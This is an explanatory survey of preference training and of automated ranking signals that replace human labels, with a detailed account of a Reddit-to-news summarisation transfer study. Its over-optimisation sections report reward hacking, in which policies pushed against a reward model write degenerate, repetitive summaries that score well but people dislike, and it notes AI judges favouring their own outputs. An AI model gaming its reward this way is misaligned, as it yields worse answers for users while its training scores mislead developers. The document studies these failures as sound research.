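# Automated Ranking Signals in Place of Human Feedback, and Their Limits for Robustness

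## How preference training works and what can replace the human ranking

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but not the habit of answering a question and stopping. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model with only this first training, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Developers therefore train the model further. Part of this is preference training, in which the model learns from rankings of its own outputs. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the rankings, but a program or another model can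 also supply them at far lower cost. It is much less clear how a model trained on such rankings behaves on material that nobody has ranked.

### From a ranking to a trained model

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first and trains the policy to imitate example responses. Developers then sample two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. This recorded choice is called a human preference label. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers seeking help chose the more helpful and honest reply, while workers trying to provoke bad behaviour marked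 the more harmful one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

A choice between two answers is not yet a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies the link. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

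$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two responses have qualities 2 and 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so people should pick the first response roughly 73 times in 100. Only the difference in quality matters, so qualities of 12 and 11 also give 73%, while a difference of 3 gives 95%. Comparisons therefore show only the relative quality of responses to the same prompt, not their absolute quality.

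A reward model estimates these hidden qualities. Developers commonly build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly by a margin of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin.

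Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses with high scores. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the output distribution of the policy $\pi$ moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on the kinds of responses it has seen, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

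The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore favors high-scoring responses more strongly. If two responses start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, the first ends up 2.7 times as likely as the second at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

Three algorithms recur in this literature:

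- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples fresh responses from the policy and raises the probability of those that score better than expected, while limiting how far one update can go.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) does the same, but takes the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the expectation.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on a fixed set of ranked pairs, with no separate reward model.

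PPO limits policy changes by clipping, which removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks and got their best results with a fraction of 20%. Scores were scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With clipping, the average score was 0.82, compared with −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

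PPO also needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without that network. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each response is scored relative to its group even when the raw signal is pass or fail. If one response in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful one receives +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four score the same, none is favored over the others.

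DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The formula for the best policy can be turned round to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that awkward term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

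DPO can run on pairs that someone ranked months ago, whereas PPO and GRPO need a score for each new output the policy produces during training. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs for each question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass would yield more than nine million outputs. Human annotators can't score that many, so a reward model is used instead. But the reward model itself needs labels on the right kind of material.

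### Why human labels run out

Price is the obvious constraint on human ranking. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about 1 dollar to more than 10 dollars, and one from an AI model less than a cent. Classifying comments is simpler than ranking long answers and costs less, but human labels are still far more expensive. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a 2026 study of hate speech detection in TikTok comments, reports spending 416 dollars on 5,000 human labels, or about 8 cents each, and 28 dollars on nearly 26,000 labels from GPT-5.2, or about a tenth of a cent each.

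Spending more on annotation does not always make the labels reliable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable supervision becomes harder to get as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields. An annotator who cannot follow a proof can still say which of two proofs reads better, and the pipeline will accept that label like any other.

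Human ranking is also difficult when the data is private. Liu and colleagues note that preference records often contain sensitive conversations and details about the annotators. A hospital, for example, may be unable to show its records to outside annotators. Automation only partly solves this problem. Lambert thinks the leading general-purpose models usually make adequate judges, except on tasks that involve substantial private information absent from the public internet.

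Then there are languages with few speakers online. *Relic* (2025), a study of Indic languages, describes the cost of collecting enough preference data for such languages as prohibitive. Borrowing a reward model from elsewhere can go badly wrong. In Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, existing open multilingual reward models scored unsafe responses *above* safe ones. A small number of local labels may go a long way, however. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, used preference data from other languages to find a good starting point for training. With only 100 comparisons in the target language, they improved win rates by up to 33.4% over baseline methods. (A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a stated alternative.)

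### Where an automated ranking gets its information

Neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the training objectives depend on who did the ranking, so any procedure that orders two responses, or gives each a number, can replace the annotator. We call such a procedure an automated ranking signal if no person judges the outputs being ranked. The useful way to sort these signals is by the source of their information.

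| Signal | What the ranking rests on | Does it add information the policy lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison among outputs | Measured relations between texts | Only if some of the text comes from outside the policy |
| The model's own probabilities or agreement | The policy's confidence, or the consistency of its samples | No |
| AI judge | Another model's verdict, often guided by written criteria | Yes, if the judge knows something the policy does not |
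| Stronger teacher | The assumption that the teacher's response is better | Yes, from the teacher's responses; nobody checks the ranking |
| External check | A program, a proof checker or existing text | Yes |

The "no" in the second row needs qualifying. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) addresses why self-training often improves results even though the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that it cannot create information the model did not already have. The paper's explanation is that models tend to be better at recognising a good response than at producing one. Training can then make the responses a model already rates highly more likely, a process the paper calls sharpening, and so bring out knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. This improves results where the model's confidence tracks quality,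 but entrenches mistakes where it does not.

One signal of this kind rewards the policy for sharply peaked predictions at each word. Another, the majority-vote reward, favours samples whose final answer matches the most common one. A program can also group sampled responses by meaning and score each response by the size of its group. If every sample comes from the policy, this is another measure of self-agreement. If other models contribute samples, or the program measures similarity to a text that a person wrote, the score also draws on information from outside the policy.

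An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the judge sees a prompt, two responses and one or more written principles, and picks the response that fits the principles better. The principles are still human input, but they describe what makes a response good in general, not which of the two responses is better. Google researchers later ran an experiment comparing such AI labels directly with human ones. Whether a judge adds anything depends on which model does the judging. Huang and colleagues count a model judging its own responses as a form of self-reward, whereas a separate judge adds its own knowledge, along with its own faults. Lambert cites studies that found language models to be inconsistent evaluators which favour their own responses over those of other models.

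With a stronger teacher model, researchers can rank responses without judging them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, had a larger model write responses to unlabelled prompts, then recorded its response as the winner and the dataset's original response as the loser. This ranking is a pseudo-label, a label that a model produces and training treats as correct. It is wrong whenever the original response was better, and the data doesn't mark those cases.

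External checks have the strongest claim to add information. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. He and colleagues stress that a compiler or proof checker is independent of the policy, so its results stay reliable as the policy produces harder work. They also include rewards for correctly predicting existing text, where the new information comes from the text. But these checks cover only part of what makes an answer good, since a program can pass every test and still be unreadable. Liu and colleagues observe that verifiable rewards capture only a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone.

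### Agreement, improvement and transfer

Three different results can pass for success with an automated signal, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

*RLTHF* (2025) measured how often reward models picked the response that people preferred. With labels from GPT-4o alone, accuracy was 74.7% on HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue comparisons, and 78.8% on TL;DR, which contains summary comparisons; chance is 50%. The realistic ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. When Karouzos and colleagues asked three annotators to compare answers to questions from online forums, agreement between them ranged from 69% to 77%.

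Training on a signal that agrees well with human rankings may not help, even in the setting where the signal was built, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. Bai and colleagues split their human labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. The extreme case is reward hacking, where the training reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. The labels in this experiment were human, so automation did not cause the gap, though a biased signal gives the policy more errors to exploit.

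In preference training, the source domain is the kind of prompts that have preference labels, and the target domain is the kind on which people will use the model. In one of the Sheffield tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the source was engineering questions and the target was cooking questions. Zero-shot generalisation is performance on a task or domain for which the model received no training examples or labels. If a policy has trained on cooking answers, its results on cooking are therefore not zero-shot, even if those answers were unranked.

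The generalisation gap, the score on the source domain minus the score on the target domain, is a common summary but can mislead. A model that wins 50% of comparisons in both domains has a gap of zero, while a model that wins 80% in the source domain and 65% in the target domain has a gap of 15 percentage points but is better in both.

Transfer can also depend as much on the model as on the signal. In Bai and colleagues' zero-shot tests on seven standard language tasks, preference training lowered the average score of small models and raised that of large ones.

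The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses near those on which the reward model is accurate, but it does not protect against wrong scores on new kinds of prompts, which may occur from the first sample. The Bodo reward models made this kind of error, and the researchers detected it because they had Bodo responses that they already knew to be safe or unsafe.

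## Human comparisons of Reddit summaries, tested on news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tested how well training on human rankings works for material people haven't ranked. They trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then had them summarise news articles with no further training. People rated the news summaries, so the study gives a baseline for judging automated signals. Google later tried AI labels on the same Reddit data, and Karouzos and colleagues repeated the Reddit-to-news test in 2026. The 2020 models resembled GPT-3 and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than current ones.

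### Collecting and checking the comparisons

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". From a public collection of about 3 million such posts, the team kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24–48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. This narrow range limited the effect of length on people's judgements. The posts cover a limited range of topics, and more than half come from a single forum about relationships.

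The finished dataset holds 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, some written by the original posters and others by successive versions of the models. A predecessor, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), collected up to 60,000 labels on Reddit posts and news articles. But its labellers and researchers had different ideas of what makes a good summary, and its models mostly copied text from the source.

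Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised the labelling closely. New labellers practised on shared examples for which the researchers explained their own choices, and only those who were fast enough and agreed often enough stayed on. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool so that the team could measure agreement.

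On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs. Dropping unsure answers or weaker labellers to try to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate.

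### Training the policy

The reward model started from the SFT model and trained for one pass over the comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. PPO then trained the policy on a million sampled summaries, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05.

For a single summary, the penalty is that weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the summary's probability under the policy to its probability under the SFT model. If the policy makes a summary 1,000 times as likely as the SFT model did, the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of that size means people would choose the higher-scoring of two summaries 59% of the time, so the penalty is mild for any one summary.

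On Reddit posts, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The larger policy's summaries were preferred more often than the smaller policy's, at a rate of about 65% even after correcting for their greater length.

This comparison doesn't show that ranking is a better use of people's time than writing. The SFT models imitated summaries written by Reddit users, while the policies also benefited from thousands of hours of paid, supervised labelling. Stiennon and colleagues say that testing an equal investment in high-quality written summaries would have cost too much.

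### The transfer to news

The target domain was CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles in which the websites' bullet-point highlights serve as reference summaries. People rated the overall quality of summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Summaries it learned from | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | None | 475 | 6.23 |
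| T5, a separate language model | News | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference highlights | Written by people | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B SFT model | News | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B human-feedback policy | Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model without fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B SFT model | Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

Training on human feedback about Reddit summaries also improved summaries of news articles. It added 0.84 points to the Reddit SFT model's rating and brought the policy within 0.15 points of a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Imitating Reddit summaries was not enough, since the 6.7B Reddit SFT model scored below the model with no fine-tuning. The transfer was zero-shot in that fine-tuning used no news summaries or news labels, but the models had already trained on a great deal of web text, which probably included news.

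The reference highlights were a weak baseline, however. Copying the first three sentences of the article beat every model in the table. The researchers suspected a labelling error and examined 143 comparisons between the opening sentences and the highlights. In 20 of them, labellers favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed the reader had seen the headline, and ten included information not in the article.

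Length complicates the ratings. The policy had learned to write for Reddit's 48-token limit, and its news summaries were little more than half as long as the references. Its ratings rose by 0.87 points for every extra 100 characters. If that trend continued to the references' average length, its rating would be about 6.5, higher than any in the table. But the policy almost never wrote summaries that long, so the trend may not hold at that length.

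Length may also explain part of the policy's 0.84-point lead over the Reddit SFT model, whose summaries were 48 characters shorter. The SFT model's ratings rose by 0.38 points per 100 characters. The extra length would account for about 0.2 points of the lead at that rate, or about 0.4 at the policy's own rate. At least half of the lead therefore seems to come from something other than length.

The reward model also transferred to news articles, though less convincingly than its agreement rate alone suggests. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news comparisons, almost matching the 66.9% at which labellers agreed with each other, but always choosing the longer summary agreed with them 62.4% of the time. On Reddit summaries from the 6.7B SFT model, the reward model reached 69.7% and the length rule 56.9%. The reward model's advantage over the length rule therefore shrank from about 13 points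 on Reddit to 4 on news.

### Selecting by word overlap and by learned reward

ROUGE automatically scores a summary by counting the words and word sequences it shares with a reference summary. No one has to judge the output, but someone must first write the reference. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models for choosing summaries. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries of the same post and a program keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger selection.

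People judged summaries selected by ROUGE or by a reward model from up to 2,048 samples per post, all generated by the 1.3B SFT model. With ROUGE, human-judged quality peaked early and at a substantially lower level than with the reward model, and it deteriorated faster as the number of samples grew.

ROUGE was least useful on the best summaries. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs from the SFT models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the human-feedback policy. Some of this decline occurred because the policy's summaries were harder to compare. Labellers agreed with each other on only about 60% of the policy's pairs, down from 71% for the SFT model of the same size. The reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of the policy's pairs.

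The researchers also tested ranking summaries by the SFT model's confidence, measured as the total probability it gave to each one. Among the policy's outputs, labellers preferred the more probable summary 47–48% of the time, slightly less than chance. Total probability falls as a text gets longer, so this method chose the shorter summary about 70% of the time, while the labellers tended to prefer longer ones.

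### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation people liked them less even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, higher predicted quality was associated with lower human preference.

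The main policies ended at a KL divergence of 14–18 from the SFT model. A policy at about 250 summarised a request for advice on learning gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by complaints and a plea for help, and it used nearly the same phrases for quite different posts. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking that begins when training pushes a policy too far towards high scores.

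Mapping the whole curve with human judges would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

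$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ the later loss; this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Since the KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, quality peaks at around 150 samples with a gain of 1, and the gain drops to 0.75 by about 22,000 samples.

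Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes, the first of which is noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus a random error, the highest scores are partly luck. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real. But quality would still go up, so this kind of noise cannot explain the decline.

The second cause is that the selected outputs stop resembling those in the reward model's training data. Optimisation can cause this even when the prompts never change. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A new domain adds a further shift away from the training data.

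In this experiment, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it was less protective than its purpose implies. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. More labels helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

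In the most recent work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the best improvement a policy can achieve is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Letting the KL divergence exceed about $\log M$ brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak score, though $\log M$ without the square root often fitted almost as well. Returns diminish steeply, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

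Aouad and colleagues' theory can also roughly account for transfer, by multiplying $M$ by the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If that share is one in a hundred, 300,000 comparisons count as 3,000, and the theoretical ceiling on improvement falls by about a fifth. This estimate is probably optimistic for a real change of domain, because the theory assumes ideal use of the labels and so ignores the errors a reward model makes on unfamiliar text. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with actual policy training.

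DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it does not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4 win rates used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

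All of these studies located the peak using judgements from outside the training signal, made by people, a gold model or GPT-4. The training reward can't be used to find the peak because it keeps rising past it. A developer without trusted judgements in the target domain can train cautiously, but has no direct way to tell whether the policy has passed its peak there.

### A second test, against supervised fine-tuning

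Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta that is now old. They compared SFT, PPO with a reward model, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Best-of-16 sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy, which helps separate the reward model's effect from that of reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged each summary against a reference.

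Of the three policies, best-of-16 did best and SFT did worst on both Reddit and news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so preference training raised quality in both domains but didn't reduce the drop from Reddit to news. The reward model's accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news, where people also agree with each other less.

The PPO policy's advantage over the SFT model on news depends heavily on GPT-4's ratings. In a small check, GPT-4 rated the PPO policy's summary above the reference for 24% of news articles and the SFT model's for 8%, while human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference for 30%. With only 25 articles per model, this check can't show that the two models were equally good, but it leaves the 2020 ratings as the main human evidence for transfer.

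Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions. On AlpacaEval, a moderately different set of instructions, PPO and SFT lost about the same amount of performance, although PPO's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by roughly 3.5 percentage points. PPO lost much less than SFT on a harder test of requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. They suggest that the benefit of human feedback grows as the new task gets further from the training data. The news results do not show this pattern, though the idea is plausible.

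Theory does not yet predict which transfers will work. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on generalisation error that halves when the amount of data quadruples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that adequately cover the relevant features, and a new domain may break the second assumption. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) extends the theory to policies that drift away from the reward model's training data, and calls theoretical understanding of the subject "largely absent".

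### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the summaries differed in wording, meaning and logical content. For LLaMA, the drawback of PPO was that it sharply reduced variety in wording and meaning compared with SFT, with no clear change in logical content.

In the exact figures reported for OPT, an older family of models, the wording score at 6.7 billion parameters fell from 0.79 under SFT to 0.07 under PPO, and the meaning score fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Given the same post 16 times, the PPO model wrote almost the same summary each time. It still wrote different summaries for different posts. When diversity was measured across posts, the two OPT models tied in both wording and meaning, and LLaMA lost only a little.

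A reader who wants one good summary may not mind this loss of variety, but it matters more in story writing or in generating varied attacks to test another model's safety. It also limits further training on rankings. Best-of-N gains little when all N outputs are nearly identical, and GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to as much as 1.0, performance fell and the summaries of a given post became less varied, even though the penalty is meant partly to prevent such a collapse in variety. This is odd, because the formula for the best policy predicts that a heavier penalty will keep the output closer to the more varied SFT model. Imperfect optimisation is one possible reason, but they did not test it.

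Later research has found similar losses in other settings. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which preference training consistently reduced variety compared with SFT, including some that used AI feedback instead of human labels. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the same effect in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. As a model concentrated on its successful answers to some questions, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied, so it had fewer chances to find a correct one.

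## Rankings computed from text similarity, likely replies and formal specifications

Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of supervised labelling to rank their summaries. Other researchers rank responses without using annotators or a language model as a judge. One method ranks a response by how closely it resembles the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Another estimates how likely a satisfied user's reply would be. A third converts the response into a simple state machine and counts how many formal specifications it satisfies. People still shape each ranking, but only before the model produces any responses.

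### Similarity to the other responses

Yang and Kasneci (2024), in *Is Crowdsourcing Breaking Your Bank?*, rank a model's responses by comparing them with one another. They sample several varied responses to each prompt, then use two older algorithms, TextRank and ISODATA, to rank the responses and cluster them by meaning. They train a reward model on the ranking and use it to train the policy with PPO.

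TextRank adapts PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to order web pages. It treats each text as a point in a network and weights the links between points by similarity. A text scores well if it resembles other texts that also score well. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between texts $i$ and $j$, the score of text $i$ is

$$S_i = (1-d) + d \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq j} w_{jk}}\, S_j,$$

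where $d$ is usually 0.85. ISODATA assigns each text to the nearest cluster centre, then splits clusters that are too spread out and merges those that are too close together, so the number of clusters can change as it runs.

Suppose a model gives four answers to the question of what temperature water boils at at sea level. Answers A, B and C say 100°C in different words, and D says 90°C. With the invented similarities below, TextRank gives these scores:

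| | A | B | C | D | TextRank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.16 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.52 |

The most typical answer ranks first, the least typical ranks last, and the ranking is correct. But if the question is the capital of Australia, and A, B and C are "Sydney" while D is "Canberra", the same similarities would produce the same scores and put the only correct answer last. PPO would then make the policy more likely to answer "Sydney".

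A similarity measure can also give a high score to texts that share wording but differ in content. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" differ by one word, so a crude measure could rate them as more similar than two correct answers of different lengths. Measures based on meaning reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Yang and Kasneci tested the method with two language models on three tasks and reported considerably higher BLEU, GLEU and METEOR scores than the baselines. Like ROUGE, these metrics rely largely on word overlap, so they have much the same weakness. Yang and Kasneci also checked the rankings by hand and found them highly consistent with human rankings, which is more direct evidence that the signal works. But overall agreement can be high even if the method fails on prompts where most samples share a mistake, which is where human ranking would help most.

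*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a later method that uses the same idea and reports more detailed results. Majority voting on final answers does not work for summaries or translations because outputs with the same meaning can differ greatly in wording (*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, 2026). *Semantic Voting* therefore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. It samples 64 responses to each input and uses a small embedding model to turn each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program then groups the responses and keeps only the largest group. Within that group, the response with the highest average similarity to the others becomes the winner, the one with the lowest becomes the loser, and DPO trains on the pair.

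Discarding the smaller groups would probably remove D in the example above, leaving A as the winner and C as the loser. If D is the correct answer, Canberra, training no longer penalises it directly. But the answer in both A and C is Sydney, so training on this pair cannot teach the policy that Sydney is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish. BLEU rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. A separate automatic measure of translation quality rose in 23 and stayed level in the other. The gains varied a lot. The smallest Qwen model's BLEU on French rose from 13.6 to 20.3, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best translator before training, gained only 0.4–0.6 points in each language.

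The alternatives to semantic voting were less stable. Training the smallest Qwen model on its own judgements of its translations cut its German BLEU score from 16.1 to 3.5. Entropy minimisation, which trains a model to make confident predictions, reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's German score from 20.2 to zero, though it beat semantic voting in all four languages for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Semantic voting also took at most a few per cent of the time that these alternatives needed.

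Ranking by typicality suits translation because a competent model's samples usually share the right meaning and differ in their errors, so the most typical one is often among the best. It is less suitable for prompts that ask for an original story or an uncommon fact. It also favours the least varied responses, which could add to the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found with human feedback, although Jiang and colleagues' translation and summarisation scores do not measure variety.

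### The likelihood of a satisfied reply

In conversation, people reveal whether an answer helped them by what they say next. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) uses this to score answers without waiting for a real user to reply. The researchers wrote 60 possible replies, 30 positive and 30 negative, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That's not what I was asking." The replies cover three aspects of helpfulness: understanding the user, being engaging and following instructions.

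A chat model then reads the prompt and the response and calculates how probable each reply would be as the user's next message. The model doesn't write a reply or give an opinion. For each aspect $t$, with $F_t^+$ and $F_t^-$ as the sets of ten positive and ten negative replies, the score of response $r$ to prompt $p$ is

$$s_t(r) = \frac{1}{|F_t^+|}\sum_{f \in F_t^+} \log P(f \mid p, r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F_t^-|}\sum_{f \in F_t^-} \log P(f \mid p, r).$$

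The final score is the average over the three aspects. If the positive replies after one response have an average log probability of −14 and the negative ones −18, the score is the difference, 4. If the averages after another response are −15 and −13, the score is −2, so the first response ranks higher.

A response that ends in a question makes both thanks and complaints less likely, because the user will probably answer the question instead. Subtracting one average from the other removes some of that effect. With Llama 3 8B as the scoring model, the full formula agreed with the recorded preference 66.4% of the time on average across eight benchmarks of paired responses, compared with 54.7% using only the positive replies and 57.5% using only the negative ones.

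That average compares well with some reward models trained on large sets of labels and poorly with others. It was about the same as the 65.7% for GPT-3.5 acting as a judge, and well above the 56.3% for choosing the response to which Llama 3 assigned the higher probability. But the reward model Starling reached 69.3%, and ArmoRM, trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76.3% on the seven benchmarks that did not overlap with its training data.

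The average also overstates the method's accuracy, because it gives a benchmark of 358 easy pairs, on which follow-up likelihood scored 90.5%, the same weight as one with more than 18,000 pairs. On the four largest benchmarks, follow-up likelihood's accuracy was between 56% and 59%. Weighting all eight benchmarks by their number of pairs gives an accuracy of about 58% for follow-up likelihood and about 63% for Starling, both much lower than their unweighted averages.

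On four benchmarks where responses have individual ratings, the average correlation between the score and the rating was 0.43, compared with 0.11 for the response's own probability and 0.50 for ArmoRM. The method was much better at ranking whole models. Across 30 chat models, its average scores correlated at 0.90 with ratings from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Averaging over 865 responses per model cancels much of the error in individual scores. Preference training can't rely on such averages, because it learns from the ordering of individual responses.

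One reply, "What are you trying to say?", averaged 66.6% accuracy on the paired benchmarks, about the same as all 60 replies together. It was less useful for predicting ratings. The researchers found this reply using the benchmarks themselves, so someone working in a domain without labels would not have known to pick it.

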